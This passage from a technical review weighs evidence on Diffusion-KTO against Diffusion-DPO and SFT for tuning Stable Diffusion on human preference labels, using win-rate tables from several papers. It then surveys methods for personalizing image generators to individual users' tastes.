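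The first version of their paper has these win rates for Diffusion-KTO:

| Rival | Prompts | Aesthetics | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pick-a-Pic | 82.8% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 56.4% | 60.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPS v2 | 70.0% | 74.5% | 72.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PartiPrompts | 68.3% | 60.2% | 66.9% | 52.3% | 52.8% |
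| SFT | Pick-a-Pic | 56.0% | 73.0% | 60.6% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| SFT | HPS v2 | 54.1% | 62.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| SFT | PartiPrompts | 50.3% | 58.6% | 54.7% | 54.2% | 51.4% |
| Diffusion-DPO | Pick-a-Pic | 70.4% | 59.6% | 74.2% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| Diffusion-DPO | HPS v2 | 58.8% | 58.6% | 63.9% | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| Diffusion-DPO | PartiPrompts | 59.5% | 48.3% | 59.3% | 48.6% | 48.2% |

The Pick-a-Pic test set has 500 prompts, so win rates on it have a margin of error of about 4 points. Diffusion-KTO clearly beat Diffusion-DPO there on aesthetics, PickScore and HPS v2, and roughly tied with it on CLIP and ImageReward. Its lead was smaller on the other two prompt sets, and on PartiPrompts it had no lead on PickScore.

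Diffusion-KTO also beat conditional SFT on four of the five scorers but did slightly worse on aesthetics, where it won 46% to 50% of comparisons. It won 74% to 97% of comparisons against AlignProp. Li and colleagues found AlignProp's images oversaturated and suspected that the model had learned to exploit its scorer.

Li and colleagues chose the utility function, the share of liked images and $\beta$ using PickScore on the HPS v2 prompts. That gave Diffusion-KTO some advantage in the PickScore comparison on those prompts, although its lead on the Pick-a-Pic prompts was about as large.

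### Swapped column headings

In the current version of the paper, the HPS v2 and ImageReward headings seem to be swapped in the main tables of win rates and mean scores. Mean HPS v2 scores for this model are usually near 0.27, while ImageReward scores vary much more and can be negative. The mean scores under each heading fit the other scorer, and the paper's text and another of its tables are also consistent with a swap.

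The first version supports this reading, since its table and text both give win rates over Stable Diffusion 1.5 of 86.4% on HPS v2 and 60.6% on ImageReward. With the headings corrected, the current version has a similar ImageReward win rate of 62.0%. Readers who take the current headings literally would conclude that Diffusion-KTO improved ImageReward greatly and HPS v2 only modestly, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found.

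### The human study

Li and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare images. The workers saw a prompt and two images side by side, without knowing which methods had made them, and had to choose one. The 100 prompts came from HPS v2, with 25 each for animation, concept art, painting and photography. Li and colleagues avoided Pick-a-Pic prompts because some were suggestive or otherwise inappropriate.

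The workers preferred Diffusion-KTO's image to the original model's 75% of the time and to Diffusion-DPO's 69% of the time. The study collected 300 responses. If these were spread evenly over three comparisons, each win rate rests on 100 responses, and the 95% margin of error for the second figure is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.69\times 0.31}{100}} \approx 0.09$$

The true rate would then probably lie between 60% and 78%. If all 300 responses concerned Diffusion-DPO, the margin would be about 5 points. Both margins are somewhat too narrow if the same worker judged many pairs or several workers judged the same pair, because the responses would not be independent.

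Even with the wider margin, this is good evidence that people preferred this Diffusion-KTO model to this Diffusion-DPO model on prompts of this kind. It is weaker evidence for comparing the two losses, because each model came from a separate project with its own training settings.

### Unsafe images

On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Li and colleagues' safety checker flagged 5.4% of Diffusion-KTO's images, 5.8% of Diffusion-DPO's and 4.4% of the original model's. If Li and colleagues checked one image for each of the 500 prompts, these percentages correspond to 27, 29 and 22 images. The two tuned models would then differ by only two images, and even the increase over the original model could be chance. These rates therefore give no reason to choose one method over the other.

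### Later tests

Four later papers tested Diffusion-KTO and Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as baselines for new methods of their own, so the researchers had no obvious reason to favour either one.

- Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, let the reference model change during training.
- Wu and colleagues developed Diffusion-DRO, the method described earlier that learns from 500 selected images.
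- Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, apply what a model has learned about preferences while it generates an image.
- Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, change the Diffusion-DPO loss so that some parts of the image and some denoising steps count more than others.

The table shows their results on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, with Diffusion-DPO's score first and Diffusion-KTO's second. HPS v2 means are multiplied by 100.

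| Test | Prompts | Checkpoints | Measure | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 500 | Released | Mean score | 21.09 / **21.37** | 26.94 / **27.77** | 0.14 / **0.59** |
| Wu and colleagues | 500 | Released | Mean score | 21.00 / **21.17** | 27.22 / **27.88** | 0.34 / **0.67** |
| Xu and colleagues | 500 | Released | Mean score | 20.95 / **21.11** | 25.86 / **28.10** | 0.25 / **0.62** |
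| Jiang and colleagues | 424 | Released | Win rate over original model | **76.4%** / 72.6% | 67.7% / **78.1%** | 60.6% / **75.0%** |
| Kang and colleagues | 500 | Retrained | Mean score | **21.36** / 21.19 | 27.19 / **27.46** | 0.32 / **0.41** |
| Wu and colleagues | 500 | Retrained after SFT | Mean score | **21.31** / 21.25 | 28.08 / **28.11** | **0.79** / 0.76 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the researchers generated and selected images differently. For example, the original model's mean ImageReward score was −0.07 for Kang and colleagues but 0.18 for Wu and colleagues.

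Diffusion-KTO leads on every score in the first four rows except PickScore in the test by Jiang and colleagues. In that test, its win rate against the original model, averaged over six scorers and two prompt sets, was 69.9%, compared with 63.8% for Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-KTO also comes out ahead of Diffusion-DPO in Bai and colleagues' comparison of TGO with other methods.

These four rows are much weaker evidence than they seem, because they all test the same released checkpoints. New prompts and random seeds make the measurement more precise, but they cannot show whether another training run would give the same ranking. If the released Diffusion-DPO model happened to be poor, that would affect all four tests.

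Later ImageReward results also disagree with those of Li and colleagues, who found a tie between Diffusion-KTO and Diffusion-DPO. In the three later tests that reported mean scores, the released Diffusion-KTO model scored at least twice as high as the released Diffusion-DPO model. Kang and colleagues measured Diffusion-KTO's win rate over the original Stable Diffusion model at 78.9%, and Jiang and colleagues measured it at 75.0%, compared with about 61% in Li and colleagues' test.

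Swapped headings don't explain this gap, since it remains after correcting them. Using median images doesn't either, because medians reduce the luck in a comparison and should push win rates further from 50%. In the first version of the paper, the ImageReward win rates are within 6 points of the CLIP win rates for every rival and prompt set, but the two scorers differ much more in the later tests. The original ImageReward measurement may have been wrong, and if so, the error probably made Diffusion-KTO look worse than it was.

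### How independent the scorers are

The scorers also share some biases. PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward all learned from comparisons of generated images, so a glossier style could raise all three scores without making the images more useful.

Xu and colleagues therefore provide a helpful check, using two benchmarks that test whether images match their prompts. GenEval tests properties such as the number, colour and position of objects, and T2I-CompBench tests similar combinations of objects and attributes. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

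| Model | GenEval average | T2I-CompBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.438 | 0.339 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.459 | 0.352 |
| SFT | 0.488 | 0.387 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.488 | 0.389 |

Diffusion-KTO outscored Diffusion-DPO on both benchmarks, so its advantage is not only stylistic. But it was worse at placing objects correctly, scoring 0.055 on that part of GenEval against 0.063 for Diffusion-DPO.

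SFT on the preferred images alone matched Diffusion-KTO almost exactly on both benchmarks. It also scored slightly higher than Diffusion-KTO with all five automatic scorers in the same paper. This comparison also used released checkpoints, but Kang and colleagues trained their own SFT model and got a similar result.

### Training both methods again

Kang and colleagues trained new versions of Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO on Pick-a-Pic version 2. The table gives each model's average win rate over Stable Diffusion 1.5 on five scorers.

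| Model | Pick-a-Pic | PartiPrompts | HPS v2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released | 67.1% | 62.9% | 67.9% |
| Diffusion-DPO, retrained | 69.4% | 64.9% | 70.5% |
| Diffusion-KTO, released | 76.5% | 72.7% | 77.2% |
| Diffusion-KTO, retrained | 74.2% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| SFT | 76.8% | 72.3% | 77.7% |

Retraining shrank Diffusion-KTO's average lead over Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic prompts from 9.4 points to 4.8. It also reversed the order on PickScore, where the retrained Diffusion-DPO model beat the original model 80.4% of the time and the retrained Diffusion-KTO model did so 75.2% of the time. Diffusion-DPO also took the lead on CLIP, while Diffusion-KTO kept a large lead on HPS v2 and aesthetics. Which method seems better therefore depends on both the scorer and the training run.

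Diffusion-DPO trained on batches of 2,048 pairs for 1,000 steps, or about 4.1 million images counting repeats. Diffusion-KTO trained on batches of 8 images for 50,000 steps, or 400,000 images, so it reached its higher average with about a tenth as many images. But Kang and colleagues had lengthened its training from the published 10,000 steps to improve performance, and it still performed worse than the released Diffusion-KTO model.

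A possible reason is batch size, which differs between the two versions of Li and colleagues' paper. The first version describes 16 GPUs with two images each, or 32 images per step, while the current one describes four GPUs and 8 images per step. Kang and colleagues used the smaller batch. If the released model was trained with the larger batch, its training and its estimate of the reference point would both have been less noisy.

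Kang and colleagues then changed the training procedure in two ways. First, they regularly replaced the reference model with a copy of the model being trained, but stopped once the reference model had moved a set distance from the original. Second, they trained more often on very noisy images and gave the implicit reward more weight on them, because it tends to be small there.

With both changes, Diffusion-DPO's average on Pick-a-Pic prompts rose from 69.4% to 78.8%, while Diffusion-KTO's rose only from 74.2% to 75.3%. Diffusion-DPO then led on all three prompt sets. Updating the reference model alone raised its average to 76.8%, which was most of the gain. Simply loosening the original training did not work. Cutting $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000 barely changed the average, and multiplying the learning rate by five ruined the model.

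This suggests that the usual Diffusion-DPO recipe keeps the model too close to its starting point. Kang and colleagues note that images from Diffusion-DPO often differ only subtly from the original model's. Some of Diffusion-KTO's advantage in the other tests may therefore come from moving further towards the training images rather than from making better use of likes and dislikes.

Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They took 5,000 pairs from the Pick-a-Pic validation set and checked how often each model gave the preferred image a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

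| Model | Preferred image has the higher implicit reward |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released | 48.3% |
| Diffusion-KTO, released | 50.7% |
| SFT | 50.7% |
| Diffusion-DPO with both changes | 60.1% |

Neither released model had learned to tell preferred from rejected images in new pairs, even though both produced better images than the original model. Implicit rewards estimated from denoising errors are noisy, which may hide a small ability to tell the images apart. But the improvement in Diffusion-KTO's images cannot depend much on such an ability. A simpler explanation, suggested earlier, is that Stable Diffusion 1.5 improves by imitating images from better generators.

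### Starting from a fine-tuned model

If most of Diffusion-KTO's benefit comes from imitating good images, it should add little to a model that has already had SFT. Wu and colleagues ran this test. Starting from their SFT model, the one tuned on 500 top-scoring Pick-a-Pic images, they continued with either Diffusion-KTO or Diffusion-DPO, using each method's official code. These are the mean scores for 16,000 images per model on HPS v2 prompts:

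| Model | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetics | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.92 | 27.36 | 6.22 | 0.3532 | 0.224 |
| SFT | 21.55 | 28.74 | 6.65 | 0.3415 | 0.755 |
| SFT, then Diffusion-KTO | 21.56 | 28.74 | 6.64 | 0.3416 | 0.756 |
| SFT, then Diffusion-DPO | 21.66 | 28.77 | 6.64 | 0.3454 | 0.800 |

Adding Diffusion-KTO after SFT changed almost nothing, while adding Diffusion-DPO raised PickScore by 0.11 and ImageReward by 0.045, and regained about a third of the CLIP score that SFT had lost. Results were similar on Pick-a-Pic prompts, where PickScore was 21.24 after SFT, 21.25 after adding Diffusion-KTO and 21.31 after adding Diffusion-DPO. The exception there was HPS v2, on which Diffusion-DPO was 0.03 points behind.

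These gains are small and come from one training run per method. But with so many images, the PickScore gap of 0.10 between the two final models is larger than chance differences between images would normally produce.

The gradient described earlier suggests why Diffusion-KTO might stall here. With 80% liked images, it initially pulls the model mostly towards the average liked image in Pick-a-Pic. That may not help a model that has just learned from the 500 highest-scoring images, since the average liked image is worse than those. Diffusion-DPO weights the preferred and rejected images in each pair equally, so the model keeps learning the difference between them.

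Undertraining could also explain the result. Kang and colleagues found it useful to train Diffusion-KTO five times as long as its published recipe specifies, and Wu and colleagues may have kept to the original length. But the published recipe substantially improved the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, so undertraining would have to matter more after SFT than before it. A run with more steps and a lower share of liked images would help separate these explanations.

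Wu and colleagues' human study is consistent with the automatic scores. Workers compared images from Diffusion-DRO with those from each of the models tuned after SFT, using 60 prompts per comparison and 35 responses per prompt. Most workers preferred Diffusion-DRO's image to Diffusion-KTO's on 40 of the 60 prompts and to Diffusion-DPO's on 34. Diffusion-DPO therefore did better against Diffusion-DRO than Diffusion-KTO did, but the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Each comparison also used different prompts, and workers did not compare Diffusion-KTO with Diffusion-DPO directly.

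Xu and colleagues report a related result for pairwise training. As a control for their own method, they further trained an SFT model with a version of the Diffusion-DPO loss that weights all parts of the image equally. ImageReward rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and PickScore from 21.18 to 21.24, but the GenEval average fell from 0.488 to 0.471. The control also included an extra loss term based on the midpoint of the two images, so the gains may not come entirely from the pairs. The result supports the view that comparisons contain information that SFT misses, but not that they help with every aspect of an image.

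### Stable Diffusion XL and newer models

None of the four later papers tests Diffusion-KTO on Stable Diffusion XL. Li and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 as well as 1.5, but both are older models that can gain more from training on the images in Pick-a-Pic. This is a good reason to doubt that the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would carry over to XL.

SFT, which rivals Diffusion-KTO on the older model, made Stable Diffusion XL worse on most scorers in Xu and colleagues' tests:

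| Stable Diffusion XL | PickScore | HPS v2 (× 100) | ImageReward | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.87 | 28.69 | 0.744 | 28.41 |
| SFT | 21.48 | 28.29 | 0.647 | 28.53 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.26 | 30.05 | 0.934 | 29.02 |

Many Pick-a-Pic images come from weaker generators than Stable Diffusion XL, so training it to imitate even the preferred ones can lower its quality. Diffusion-KTO usually trains on a mix of 80% liked images, which would pull the model towards them. Diffusion-KTO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO would therefore probably shrink or reverse on Stable Diffusion XL unless developers lowered that share.

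The problem lies in that pull, and single labels can be used without it. Jiang and colleagues tested a method that does so, called contrastive preference-guided diffusion (cPGD). It adapts classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in which a model predicts the noise both with and without the prompt and then exaggerates the difference. In cPGD, one copy of the model trains only on preferred images and another only on rejected ones, both with the ordinary denoising loss. At each generation step, the noise prediction is

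$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{+} - \epsilon_{-})$$

where $\epsilon_{+}$ and $\epsilon_{-}$ are the predictions of the two copies and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. Whatever the preferred and rejected images have in common, such as the style of a weaker generator, tends to cancel in the subtraction. Training never raises the denoising error on a rejected image, so it also avoids the runaway errors that can occur when a loss pushes a model away from such images.

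Jiang and colleagues compared cPGD with PGD, which applies the same kind of guidance using a model they had trained with Diffusion-DPO. The table gives average win rates over the original model on six scorers and two prompt sets.

| Method | Training data used as | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released | Pairs | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Diffusion-KTO, released | Single labels | 69.9% | Not tested |
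| PGD | Pairs | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| cPGD | Single labels | 68.8% | 70.8% |

On Stable Diffusion XL, cPGD did about as well as PGD and better than the released Diffusion-DPO model. This is the best evidence here that single labels can work on a stronger model, although the labels again came from Pick-a-Pic's pairs. Each generation step with cPGD needs predictions from three models instead of one. Jiang and colleagues reduced this computation by training a single model to reproduce the combined prediction, and that model kept the advantage in their tests.

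For still newer image models, the evidence on Diffusion-KTO amounts to Bai and colleagues' unscored FLUX samples, which include no comparison with Diffusion-DPO.

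## Tuning a model to one user's likes and dislikes

Diffusion-KTO learned from the pooled choices of thousands of people, but a like button in an image app could also record one person's taste. Li and colleagues suggest tuning a model to a single user with such data, and tested the idea on two simulated users, each with a simple rule for what to like.

### Two simulated users

The first user likes red pictures. Li and colleagues took images and captions from the Pick-a-Pic training set and raised the values in the images' red channel. They labelled the altered versions as liked and the originals as disliked. The second user likes any image that scores at least 7 on the LAION aesthetics predictor and dislikes the rest. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 averages about 5.3 on this scale, well below the user's threshold.

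For each user, the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their usual settings and tracked one number during training. For the first user, they tracked "redness", the average intensity of the red channel minus the average intensity of all the channels. For the second, they tracked the aesthetics score. In their sample images, the first model makes pictures redder while changing their content very little, and the second adds finer detail and more colours and textures.

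The experiments show that Diffusion-KTO can move a model towards a consistent rule, but no real person took part. Li and colleagues did not vary the number of labels or compare the results with SFT on the liked images, which would presumably make pictures redder too. Each user's score measured the same property that determined the labels, so it could not reveal side effects.

Both users are also much easier to learn from than a person would be. Every red image has a disliked counterpart with the same caption and content, so the two differ only in colour and the difficulty of the prompt can't matter. The aesthetics predictor learned from many people's ratings, so the second user's taste is fairly conventional. Neither user makes mistakes or changes their mind.

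### From 80,000 draws to a few hundred votes

The published settings imply about 80,000 image draws per user. Someone who judged an image every three seconds would need about 67 hours to label that many, or 11 years at 20 votes a day. Even very active users vote far less. *Personalize at Test Time* selected the 631 people with the most recorded choices in the first version of Pick-a-Pic, and 241 of them had made 110 choices or fewer. Splitting each choice into a like and a dislike would give each of those 241 people at most 220 labels.

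Training can reuse images. With 100 liked and 100 disliked images, and the usual 80% of samples drawn from the liked ones, it would use each liked image about 640 times and each disliked one about 160 times. The main Diffusion-KTO run never used most of its images.

So much repetition raises the risk of overfitting, in which the model learns the specific images instead of the user's taste. Saturation helps a little, because each liked image loses influence as the model gets better at denoising it. But saturation only limits how far the model moves, and the model may still move in the wrong direction. If most of someone's liked images are close-ups in soft light, the labels don't show whether the person likes close-ups, soft light or both.

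Each user would also need a separate set of weights. The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 860 million weights, which take up 1.7 GB at two bytes each, so a million users would need 1.7 million GB. LoRA can cut the storage to a few megabytes per user, and having fewer adjustable weights should also reduce overfitting. The service would still have to run training for every user and load the right weights for every request.

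### Harsh and lenient raters

People also differ in how easily they click "like". Under the simple voting model used earlier, the right reference point is $s - b(c)$, where $s$ is the person's standard and $b(c)$ is the baseline for the prompt. If the baseline is 5, a harsh rater with a standard of 7 has a reference point of 2, and a lenient rater with a standard of 3 has a reference point of −2. For an image exactly at the baseline, the harsh rater clicks "like" 12% of the time and the lenient rater 88% of the time.

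Diffusion-KTO can't represent this difference, because its estimate doesn't depend on the votes, and clamping the estimate at zero rules out the lenient rater's −2. A midpoint between liked and disliked images, as in BCO, would adapt better if developers computed it separately for each user.

The best balance between likes and dislikes would also change. For images of this quality, a like from the harsh rater is rare and carries about 3.1 bits of information, while a dislike carries only 0.2. For the lenient rater, these figures are reversed. Drawing liked images 80% of the time therefore suits the harsh rater, but for the lenient rater it would mean training the model mostly on ordinary images.

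If developers pool the votes, differences in standards can distort training as uneven voting habits do, for example by pushing the model away from subjects that harsh raters often ask for. When one person compares two images, that person's standard cancels out, as does the baseline. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not settle how reference points vary between individuals.

### Tastes that depend on the prompt

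A single vote also combines several opinions. *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei et al., 2024) gives the example of someone who likes cool colours and realistic art but dislikes pixel art. This person has to label a piece of pixel art in cool colours as either liked or disliked, and neither label records the reason.

Whether a user likes an image can also depend on the prompt. Someone who dislikes cartoons may still want one for a child's birthday card. A diffusion model receives the prompt, so in principle it can learn that a taste applies only to some requests. But it needs votes on several kinds of prompt to learn this, which leaves even fewer votes for each kind.

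### Describing taste in words

ViPer deals with the ambiguity by asking users to explain their preferences. Users choose some images from a set of about 50 in varied styles and write what they like or dislike about each. A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, turns the comments into a list of liked attributes and a list of disliked ones, such as "muted colours" or "rough brushstrokes". Salehi and colleagues trained this model on comments that GPT-4 wrote for 5,000 simulated people.

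The image generator itself stays frozen. If $E$ is the encoder that turns text into numbers for the generator, ViPer replaces the encoded prompt $E(c)$ with

$$E(c) + a\,\big[E(\text{likes}) - E(\text{dislikes})\big]$$

where the user sets the strength $a$ with a slider, normally between 0 and 1. At each generation step, ViPer also predicts the noise once for the likes and once for the dislikes, and steers the image by the difference. This resembles cPGD, but with two descriptions in place of two trained models. The prompt keeps priority, so a user who dislikes Cubism can still get a Cubist picture by asking for one.

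Salehi and colleagues tested ViPer on 20 people, who each commented on 8 to 20 images. For each of 12 to 15 prompts, participants then ranked eight images, one of which was personalized using their comments. When the other seven came from the standard model, people ranked their personalized image first 86.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. This may overstate the benefit, because the personalized image was the only one with a distinctive style. In a harder test, the other seven images were personalized for other participants, and people still ranked their own first 65.4% of the time. This is good evidence that ViPer captures individual preferences, although the group was small.

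Salehi and colleagues also tried tuning Stable Diffusion for each user, with the CLIP similarity between the generated images and the written description of the user's taste as the reward. This took a lot of compute and tended to over-optimize the reward. The images lost variety, and in the worst cases the output no longer depended on the prompt and the model kept producing the same high-scoring pictures. Diffusion-KTO might not fail in the same way, since it trains on a fixed set of images and its loss saturates, while a scorer can keep rewarding more extreme pictures. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how much compute per-user tuning takes than about how well likes and dislikes would work.

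Another of their experiments is more encouraging for single labels. They trained a model to predict whether someone will like a new image from images that person had liked and disliked. On 100 simulated people, its accuracy was close to chance with very few examples but levelled off at 91.1% after about 18. The test was easy, because it compared images made for the simulated person with random ones. Still, it suggests that a model that has already learned how tastes usually vary can learn a lot about one person's taste from a few labels. But using this predictor to tune Stable Diffusion made the images worse.

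ViPer also compares its method with FABRIC, which asks only for likes and dislikes and feeds the liked and disliked images into the generation process without any training. In the example Salehi and colleagues show, FABRIC's pictures became more realistic and vibrant, although the user had said that they disliked both qualities. The user preferred ViPer's images, but one person's rankings are weak evidence that comments work better than likes and dislikes.

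### Borrowing from similar people

A system can also fill gaps in one person's feedback with feedback from people who have similar tastes. Dunlop, Zheng and colleagues (2025) do this for image editing in *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization*. They train a language model to write an editing instruction that suits the user, such as "change the sofa's color to hot pink", and a frozen image model carries it out.

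One method links each user to the attributes they like or dislike, and a small neural network turns these links into a vector describing the user's taste. A language model receives this vector along with the request. The method can produce a vector for a new user from only a few links, without retraining.

The training data contain preferred and rejected instructions, so the loss is DPO with an extra term. If $L(u)$ is the DPO loss for one of user $u$'s choices, the full loss is

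$$L(u) + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_v w_{uv}\,L(v)}{\sum_v w_{uv}}$$

Here $v$ runs over the users most similar to $u$, $w_{uv}$ measures how many attributes they share with $u$, and $L(v)$ is the loss for the same choice with $v$'s vector in place of $u$'s, so each choice also teaches the model a little about similar users. Dunlop and colleagues used three similar users and $\lambda = 0.15$. The extra term had almost no effect at $\lambda = 0.01$ and began to override the user's own taste at $\lambda = 0.5$.

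The dataset has 3,000 synthetic users, each with 48 labelled instructions. In the main study, 50 people read descriptions of ten of these users and guessed which edit each would prefer. They chose the collaborative method's edit 61.6% of the time, compared with 21.0% for ordinary DPO and 17.4% for DPO with user vectors but no sharing.

In a smaller study, ten real people marked which of 45 concepts they liked and disliked. They rated the resulting edits 4.6 out of 5 for matching their taste. When they chose between the three methods, 45% preferred the collaborative edit for a bag or a mug, 78% for a teddy bear, and 100% for an apple or a bowl. Likes and dislikes of single concepts were enough here, but a vote on a concept like "neon colours" is much clearer than a vote on a whole picture.

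### Learning a small reward for each user

*Personalize at Test Time*, from October 2026, learns from real people's past choices without changing the generator. The researchers first trained a shared evaluator that gives each image 50 scores, which summarize about 500 visual attributes. A user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores. If $f(c,x)$ is the list of scores for image $x$ and prompt $c$, then

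$$r_u(c,x) = (g + b_u)\cdot f(c,x)$$

The weights $g$ are the same for everyone, and $b_u$ describes how user $u$ differs. To limit overfitting, the fitting process penalizes large values of $b_u$, so the reward for a user with few recorded choices stays close to the average taste and moves away from it only as more choices are recorded. The system also needs to store only 50 numbers per user, compared with 860 million for a fully tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

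The researchers held out 50 choices from each of the 631 users, and the fitted rewards predicted about 77% of them correctly. To make a picture, the method starts from random noise, generates an image with Stable Diffusion 3.5, and adjusts the starting noise to raise the user's reward. It repeats this 30 times, so each picture takes at least 30 times as much computing as usual. Per-user tuning takes more computing to train, but each picture then takes only the usual amount.

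The personalized images beat the standard model's in 63.0% of comparisons. However, GPT-5.5 judged the comparisons using a profile it had written from ten of each user's choices, so it is unclear how often the users themselves would have agreed. Scores from general scorers such as PickScore did not consistently improve, which suggests that the gain was not only in overall quality.

The method needs pairs, but it could use single labels with a small change, which is to model the probability of a like as $\sigma(r_u(c,x) - s_u)$, where $s_u$ is one extra number for the user's standard. Harsh raters would get a higher $s_u$ than lenient ones. Because the reward is explicit, the formula does not contain the unknown $\beta\log Z(c)$. The evaluator would probably need some single labels in its training, since scores learned from pairs are reliable only for comparing images with the same prompt.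 *Personalize at Test Time* does not test this version.

The four approaches differ in what they ask of the user and what they train:

| Source | What the user provides | What the system keeps for each user | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Likes and dislikes on images (simulated) | A tuned image generator | The generator, separately for each user |
| Salehi and colleagues | Comments on 8 to 20 images | Two lists of attributes | A shared model that reads comments |
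| Dunlop and colleagues | Liked and disliked attributes | A vector | A shared model that writes editing instructions |
| *Personalize at Test Time* | Choices between two images | 50 weights | A shared evaluator and each user's weights |

### The majority's taste and the individual's

*Personalize at Test Time* also estimates how much a pooled model misses. For users with 31 to 60 choices for fitting, individual weights predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices, while one set of weights for everyone predicted 69.3%. The gap was between 5.5 and 7.9 points in all four groups of users. Shared taste therefore explains most of these users' choices, but a substantial part is personal.

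When people disagree and likes and dislikes have equal weight, KTO's loss favours the majority, which is another drawback of pooling feedback from many users. Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that the people who give feedback may not represent the wider population, so even this majority may be a small group.

Following the majority is more reasonable when all the votes come from one person, because the votes that don't fit are more likely to be mistakes. But they may also reflect a taste that applies only to certain prompts, and KTO would suppress that too.

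Ethayarajh and colleagues hope that cheap binary labels will make it easier to collect feedback from under-represented groups and to "serve different models to different users". This could matter to people like some of the participants in Salehi and colleagues' study, who favoured queer art and pictures of people outside traditional gender roles, while the standard model often drew "love" as a heterosexual couple. However, Dunlop and colleagues warn that a system that keeps matching a person's known tastes could create an aesthetic "filter bubble", in which that person sees fewer unfamiliar styles.
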